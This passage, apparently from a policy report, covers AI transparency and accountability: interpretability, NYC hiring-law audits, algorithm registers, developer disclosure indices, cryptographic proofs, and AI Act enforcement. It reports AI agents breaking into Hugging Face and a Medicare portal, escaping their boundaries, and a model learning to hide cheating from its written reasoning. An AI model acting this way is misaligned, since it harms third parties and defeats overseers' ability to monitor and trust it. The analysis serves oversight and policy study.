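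Interpretability researchers look inside a network for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal pattern for Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step.

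The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relies on a simplified copy of the model that does not reproduce everything the original calculates. Such research can show that a concept contributed to an answer, but a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination would want to know whether anything else did, and ruling that out is much harder.

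### Why written reasoning is an imperfect record

A model's own account of its reasoning is easier to read but may not match what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

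That account came after the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that models write before answering. When a hint added to a question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones may do better or worse.

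Training can also make the record less reliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it.

A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence when it reveals something, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

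People outside the developer often see little of an AI agent's actions and reasoning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading agents. Ten gave users a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning, and six summarised the reasoning without detailed records of tool use.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is one of the most closely studied laws requiring disclosure about algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

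Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight could conclude that it has nothing to disclose.

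The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which for a tool that selects candidates is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%), the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance says employers do not have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

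#### What employers posted

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers about half a year after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no audit might have decided that its tool was not covered, so they could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation they called "null compliance".

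Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits posted by November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Finding and processing the audits took the team hundreds of hours. The city had no central collection, employers posted audits in different parts of their websites, and some replaced an old audit with a new one at the same address. Of the 25 audit reports the team found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024.

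The contents were often hard to interpret. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes more applicants were missing from the calculation than included in it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *u* applicants are unidentified. If all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

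*s* / (*n* + *u*) and (*s* + *u*) / (*n* + *u*).

Suppose 30 of a group's 100 identified applicants were selected. If another 50 unidentified applicants all belonged to that group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 53%. If the most-selected group had a rate of 35%, the employer would report an impact ratio of 0.86, but the true figure could be as low as 0.57. On this assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

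The law also lets an employer use an audit based on other companies' data, so a posted audit may contain little or nothing about the employer's own hiring. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. One audit in the collection used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

Some of this follows from how the city wrote the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may even exclude data from certain periods, provided they disclose this in the audit.

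#### What the city did with the audits

In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of Local Law 144's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

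The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. None has been proved, but the difference suggests that the department could not judge the documents it received. It had rarely asked the city's technology office for help.

The department had taken the 32 names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing companies that had posted audits, so its check missed every employer that had posted nothing, including any that should have posted an audit. In its reply, the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to look for breaches that nobody had complained about or to study why so few people complained, citing limited resources. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias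 audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

The department has since changed direction under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and that the department has warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms. None of the law firm's examples is a case under Local Law 144, so it is too early to say whether the new staff will make the audits more useful.

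Another law may also make the audits more important. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. A rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio as evidence. This gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but also to decide that Local Law 144 does not cover it.

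#### Notice instead of audits

Illinois and Connecticut have chosen to require notices but not bias audits. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes both laws. Illinois has required employers to tell employees about the use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and its draft rules would extend the notice to job advertisements. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to state the AI tool's name and purpose, the personal data it analyses, the source of that data and whom to contact.

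Such a notice costs less than an audit and reaches the affected person directly. It may help someone spot a false record or ask for an adjustment because of a disability. It cannot show an applicant that a tool rejects women more often than men, because that requires data about the other applicants. Both states prohibit discrimination through such tools, but an applicant would have to find the evidence another way.

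### Public registers

A register collects disclosures in one place, so audits are no longer scattered over hundreds of websites. However, it covers only the systems that somebody adds to it.

The UK has a register of algorithmic tools used in government, which describes what each tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Government policy has required central departments to contribute since 2024, but there is no legal penalty for failing to do so. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records that January.

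The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. In 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They named 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so they often had little to publish.

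New York City has similar difficulties with its own tools. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city recorded more algorithmic tools than ever in March 2026. But the comptroller found that the inventory was still incomplete because agencies choose what to report. Risk assessments are also partly voluntary, and the city had no formal way for the public to raise concerns. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to provide one, but by late August the city had announced little beyond funding for six posts.

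China's register gives the state detailed information about private companies but tells the public much less. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The regulator publishes a list with short descriptions but withholds the companies' assessments of their own security risks. The state can also use the information it collects to control what people read.

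A register can make a system's existence public before anyone complains about it, which individual notices cannot do. But it is a poor measure of how much AI a government uses, because it may grow when agencies use more AI or when they report more of it. An independent survey like the Dutch one is needed to tell which.

### What AI developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure from developers of the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. With each new model of this size, they must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

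The law requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes the commitments in it enforceable. But the developer chooses those commitments, and it can promise to test for dangerous capabilities without specifying a particular test or level, which makes the framework harder to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, including the reporting of safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report.

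Congress could still limit both laws. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, released in June 2026, that would stop states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. Lawyers would probably argue over whether a duty to publish a safety framework regulates development.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

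Two research projects have measured what developers disclose voluntarily. The older, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main models, such as how much computing power they used and whether they disclose major security incidents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

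| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |

IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from test questions being in the training data.

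The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in openness. The researchers changed many of the questions in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But several companies in both editions also scored lower, including Meta, which fell 29 points, and Mistral, which fell 37. Some of these changes came from the new questions, but Wan and colleagues also found companies that had withdrawn information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

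The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company would get credit for publishing alarming test results. Because it appeared just before SB 53 took effect, it also cannot show what the law has changed.

#### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index is closer to what a company buying an agent needs to know. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries across all the agents. The gaps were larger for business agents (66% missing) than for chat assistants (44%).

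For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself. Most chat-based agents relied on documents about the underlying model, while business platforms treated safety mainly as data security and compliance with standards. Neither approach reveals much about what an agent does once it has a bank key, which is a serious gap for the payments company.

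These figures cover what developers published, and some developers may have run tests without reporting them. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 made substantial comments.

Many agents also do not identify themselves to the people and websites they deal with. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each request cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where the request came from. Software can check this small disclosure automatically, and a website can use it to decide what the agent may do.

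Responsibility for disclosure is hard to assign because most of the agents combine one company's model with another company's software, and customers then configure the result. The model's developer does not know every use, and the customer cannot examine the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient. Chris Painter, the president of METR, made a similar point at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, when he asked companies and the government to share more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and how agents have misbehaved (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

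Governments that rely on publicity alone face the same difficulty as the indices. Japan's 2025 AI law, for instance, uses guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Publicity can influence a company whose customers care about its reputation, but Meta remains one of the largest AI developers even though its score halved in a year.

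### Trade secrets, gaming and security

Companies object that disclosure gives away their work. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing a model's weights, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. Details of training data and methods are valuable too.

Access is usually tiered. The public gets a summary, auditors examine the model and records under a duty of confidentiality, and a regulator can demand everything. SB 53 has a simple version of tiered access. A developer may remove trade secrets from its published documents, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. If a regulator later obtains the full version, it can check whether the removals were justified.

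Under tiered access, people without full access have to trust the auditor. New York employers choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring tools, and Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Access can also be too limited, as it was in the six-day outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Tiered access works better if someone other than the company selects the auditor and decides what the auditor may see.

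Disclosure may also help people get round a rule. A fraudster who learns that the payments company holds payments to any supplier above £25,000 a day can steal £24,000 without triggering the hold. But the company can safely publish its rule that account numbers must match the register, because knowing the rule does not help anyone who has no registered account. Secrecy is most useful when people can easily change what a rule measures, such as payment size, without changing what it is meant to detect, such as fraud. The company can therefore tell suppliers that a daily limit exists but show the figure only to its auditor and bank.

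Disclosure can also create security risks. Audit logs may contain personal data or credentials, a published description of a flaw helps attackers until somebody repairs it, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Tiered access helps reduce these risks, as does delaying publication of flaws. A company can tell a regulator about a flaw immediately, warn others who use the same software, and publish the details after the repair. Secrecy also creates security risks, because companies that do not hear about a failure may repeat it.

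### Disclosure that nobody reads

Someone who applies for 60 jobs may receive 60 notices about automated tools and read none of them. An applicant who does read a bias audit will probably not know what an impact ratio of 0.86 means, and can do little about the result except apply elsewhere.

New York's low number of complaints is weak evidence for this objection. The hotline failed to pass on three-quarters of the test calls, so the number is a poor measure of how many people wanted to complain.

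In practice, the audits' most important readers were specialists. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected the audits, and the city took its list of 32 companies from their work. The comptroller then used the same list to show that the city's checks were poor. Publication allowed outsiders to expose weak enforcement, but it has not yet clearly helped an applicant.

If the readers are mainly specialists, the format should suit them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them together in machine-readable form and keep the old versions. Each audit would include the tool's version number and the dates of the data. These measures would not directly help individual applicants, who need a short notice at the time of the decision and a person to contact.

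### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

Cryptography offers a way to check some secret rules without trusting an auditor. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an organisation to account. The code may be unreadable, and reading it doesn't show whether the organisation ran that version. They propose that the organisation use cryptography to commit to a rule in advance and then prove that each decision followed it.

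Suppose a supplier suspects that the payments company holds its payments out of spite and not because of the daily limit, *L*. The company could prove otherwise like this:

1. Before it starts using the limit, it picks a long random number *r* and publishes the code *c* = *H*(*L*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function like the one that binds approvals to payments. The code reveals nothing useful about *L*, because the random number prevents anyone from testing every possible limit. The company also cannot later find a different limit that gives the same code.
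2. When the gate decides on a payment that would bring the supplier's total for the day to *T*, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the company knows some *L* and *r* that produce *c*, and that the gate held the payment exactly when *T* > *L*.
3. The supplier's software checks the proof against *c*. Because every supplier checks against the same code, the company cannot apply a lower limit to one of them.
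4. If the dispute reaches court, the company can show *L* and *r* to the judge, who recalculates *c*.

The proof guarantees that the company applied its rule consistently, but a bad rule, such as a limit of £5, would pass the same check. Kroll and colleagues therefore see these methods as supporting legal oversight, in which a court or regulator can examine the rule itself.

Suppliers can learn something about the rule from the decisions, though not from the proof. If the gate holds a total of £26,000, the supplier learns that the limit is lower. A fraudster who knew only that the limit was below £100,000 could find it to within £100 in about ten attempts, halving the range each time. The company would have to watch for suppliers whose bills seem to test the limit.

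Proofs about neural networks take much more computing, because they have to cover every calculation the model makes. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved the output of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 invoices would take about 2,500 hours of computing, or more than 100 machines running for 24 hours. Faster methods will reduce this time, but current models are often far larger. It is more practical for the payments company to prove what the gate did, because the gate only compares numbers.

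Such a proof would show that a particular set of weights turned a particular input into the model's answer. It would also leave that answer unexplained, because the reader would still have only the same billions of unlabelled numbers.

Proof may be more useful for test results than for single decisions. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights, then proves the result of an audit on them. A New York employer could use something similar to prove that it had calculated its impact ratios correctly from a fixed set of applicant records, without publishing the records. The proof would not show that the applicants were real or that the set was complete, so someone independent would still have to compare the records with the applications the employer received.

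## How breaches would be detected and punished

The payments company can prove cryptographically that it applied its daily limit to every supplier. Most breaches of the three rules are harder to check for, and each rule requires different evidence.

### What an inspector would have to find

Under the separation rule, an inspector would look for any place that one agent can write to and another can read. The inspector has to examine the actual network settings, credentials and storage, because the company's own diagram shows only the channels the company knows about. One practical test is to plant a meaningless string of characters in the invoice-reading agent's memory and search for it in the other agents' memories. If the string turns up, a channel exists, even if nobody intended one, but a failed search doesn't rule out a channel that the agents did not use during the test.

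A rubber-stamped approval leaves the same record as a careful one, with a name, a time and a valid signature. Timing can raise suspicion, since someone who approved 800 payments in an eight-hour day had an average of 36 seconds for each. Planting bad requests gives better evidence, because it shows how many the approvers catch. But Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, like most oversight rules, sets no minimum catch rate, so an inspector could show that the review was poor and still fail to prove a breach.

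To find an incomplete disclosure, an inspector needs a second source to compare it with. If the company left payments out of its audit log, the inspector would find them on its bank statement. If a developer ran ten safety tests and published only the nine that went well, no outsider would have a list of all ten. An employee might reveal the tenth test, or an investigator with the power to demand files might find it. Incomplete disclosure is probably the hardest of the three breaches to detect, because the organisation under inspection controls the missing evidence.

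Some AI rules are much easier to police. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Anyone who comes across such an app can see what it does and complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Members of the public cannot see a link between two of a company's agents in the same way.

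### Tools for finding breaches

Investigators first need to know whose agent did something. Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. In May, an attack involving hundreds of software packages had forced RubyGems, a public software library, to pause new registrations. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is investigating.

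Requests would be easier to attribute if agents signed them cryptographically. But an agent that has escaped its boundary may send unsigned requests, so signatures help most if websites give unsigned software less access.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for deploying agents securely (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The standards would cover tamper-proof logs, and organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents.

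A log can be made tamper-evident by linking each entry to the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is a hash function. Changing an old entry changes its code and every later one. The company could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, unless it had already given a recent code to someone else, such as its bank. The chain cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

Tests by outsiders can find problems that a developer has not looked for. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended mandatory evaluations as part of AI development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an inspection just before public release would have come too late. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve agents' written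 reasoning.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its records. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The reporting channel could be valuable because these companies may be the first outsiders to notice that a model does not match its documentation.

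Shutdown powers limit the damage once somebody has found a breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Officials would still need the other tools to find out about an agent before they could order it stopped.

### Machine-readable deployment certificates

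Most of these tools detect a breach after it has begun. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digital licence that other systems could check before dealing with an AI system. A licence would cover one deployment, meaning a particular model with its data, possible actions, human oversight, technical controls and purpose, in one jurisdiction. It would work like this:

1. The deployer submits evidence such as test results, security reports and monitoring plans. Software stores a hash of each document, so nobody can alter it later without detection.
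2. The certifying authority's software confirms that every required type of evidence is present. If something is missing, it refuses the application or sends it to a person.
3. It scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (*R*), alignment with human goals and rules (*A*), effects on third parties (*E*), human control (*C*) and auditability (*T*).
4. If every score reaches the threshold for that jurisdiction and field, the authority signs a certificate with an expiry date and any conditions.
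5. Regulators, insurers and customers can look up the certificate, and the authority can revoke it after an incident or a change in the system.

The rule in the fourth step is

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is the threshold. As with Lavi's mandatory conditions, a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low one elsewhere. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold.

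As written, the formula would give a more dangerous system a higher score and let it pass more easily, because Saparning defines *R* as the probability and severity of harm and *E* as the size of the effects on third parties. Both scales would have to be reversed, so that the safest system scores 100.

The payments company's bank could check the certificate before accepting a payment from the executor. If the company's supplier replaced the model, the old certificate would no longer describe the deployment. The hashes would prove that the evidence had not changed since the authority saw it, but not that it was true, so someone would still have to check the developer's test results.

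### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released to the Australian parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

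| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
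| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI did not warn the agency about the flaw for 83 days, and anyone else who found it in that time could also have used it. Once officials knew, they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

The known harm was small. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also began its own forensic investigation. This matters because the first account of the damage came from the company responsible. If the portal had held patient records, the same delay would have left patients unable to protect themselves for almost three months.

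A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Another 54 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, so a rule also has to require developers to review their agents' records promptly. The government lost nine more days after the email arrived. A reporting law should therefore name an office that receives reports and acts on them, including at weekends.

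Australia may not be able to punish anyone for an OpenAI agent's hack of a government portal. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that a government taskforce would examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, but that government sources initially thought this unlikely. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027.

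American law on reporting also has gaps. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that companies have no legal duty to report the hacking or misuse of their most advanced models (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Medicare breach caused neither.

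### Why the judge should not depend on the developer

OpenAI found the Medicare breach, decided when to report it and was the first to describe the damage. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that a developer's oversight of its own systems should not be called governance. Such oversight has no independent party to judge the developer, however fair the developer is.

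Sawaf gives two main reasons not to rely on a system's internal checks. First, when the same system acts and judges its own actions, one fault can affect both, so the check fails just when it is needed. The measurements of correlated errors between language models support this. Second, even if an internal check were flawless, outsiders could not confirm that without relying on the developer's word. Sawaf thinks outside regulation does not fully solve this, because the EU's AI Act depends on what developers report about their systems and becomes less effective if they stop cooperating.

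The paper cites other fields where independent oversight is already required. The US Congress tightened the rules on auditors' independence in 2002, after accounting scandals. Supervisors decide whether banks hold enough capital, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medicine may go on sale.

These precedents support a weaker conclusion than Sawaf draws. Listed companies pay their auditors, drug makers run most of the trials that regulators assess, and some large banks calculate their risks with their own models after a supervisor has approved them. In each field, the regulated company produces much of the evidence, and an outsider with the power to demand more decides whether it is good enough. This arrangement depends partly on the company's cooperation, but it still catches many problems. Few safety institutions in any field would meet Sawaf's standard, which requires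 a framework to cope with every threat, from a chatbot's bad advice to an AI system acting entirely by itself.

Sawaf proposes a separate layer of software between each AI system and its users. It would monitor everything that passes between them, apply rules written by public authorities, and be accountable to someone other than the developer. Sawaf argues that outsiders can have the same access to a model as insiders if the architecture provides it, in response to critics who might say that only insiders can see enough of a model to judge it. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper.

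The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no users, so the layer would also have to cover training and testing. If many developers used the same layer, one flaw in it could affect them all, as the flaws in OpenAI's shared service did. A government that wrote the rules for the layer could also use it to control what people ask and read.

More modest proposals concern who should do the outside checking. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, according to Sabin. In California, SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have private bodies certify AI models under the attorney general's supervision and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register addresses a weakness of private certification,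 since a developer that can choose among certifiers may look for a lenient one.

Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. New York City's consumer department was independent of the employers it regulated but missed most of the potential breaches that the state comptroller's staff found. Outside evaluators can lose control of agents too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, included independent testing organisations among those whose agents had caused incidents.

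### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that an authority detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

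Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €60 million by skipping a required safety evaluation. Its maximum fine is €300 million, so the fine deters it only if *p*, the chance of being caught and fined, is above 60/300, or 20%. This threshold rises if the authority imposes less than the maximum or the gain is larger.

| Gain from the breach | Chance needed with a €300 million fine | Chance needed with a €100 million fine |
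|---|---|---|
| €15 million | Above 5% | Above 15% |
| €60 million | Above 20% | Above 60% |
| €150 million | Above 50% | No chance is high enough |
| €400 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The value of *p* is lower than the chance of discovery, because the authority also has to prove its case. If it learned of half of all such breaches and could prove 60% of those, *p* would be 30%. The maximum fine would then cost the developer €90 million on average, which is enough to deter the €60 million breach, but a fine of half the maximum would cost €45 million on average, which is too little to deter it.

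The 3% limit is about 11 days of turnover. If breaking a rule let the developer release a model months before its competitors, the gain could easily exceed the maximum fine, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. Restricting sales would be a stronger threat. If the developer earned 20% of its turnover in the EU and the Commission kept its products off that market for three months, the developer would lose up to €500 million in sales. Its European customers would lose access to the products, which may make the Commission reluctant to act.

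A large fine can also discourage developers from reporting their own breaches. Suppose a developer finds a breach that nobody else knows about. It expects to pay a fine *f* if it reports the breach, and a fine *F* if it hides the breach and the authority catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Reporting is cheaper only if *f* < *p* × *F*. With a 10% chance of detection and a €300 million fine for hiding the breach, the fine after a prompt report would have to be below €30 million.

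Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only by searching its own records. A law that punished only the breaches a developer knew about would give developers a reason not to search. It would work better if it separately penalised failing to monitor agents and set lower fines for companies that promptly report what they find.

### Enforcement in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By early December, it had used only its power to ask questions.

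On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The office also asked developers whose models pose systemic risks (risks of widespread harm) about their additional duties, which include testing the models and reporting serious incidents.

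In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' breaches, and on 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty would do little to reveal breaches in those cases.

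The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected the EU, and how Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their safety practices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

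The companies could dispute whether the Act applies. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think it does not cover these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

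The case may be stronger for models already on sale. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale at the time, though most ran an unreleased research model. OpenAI could still argue that it was using its own product for a test. A court may have to settle the question, and until it does, developers cannot be sure how far the Commission's powers extend.

Even where the Act clearly applies, the Commission depends heavily on what developers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to develop its own capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want it to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises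 the Commission, but advice alone does not enable it to verify developers' claims.

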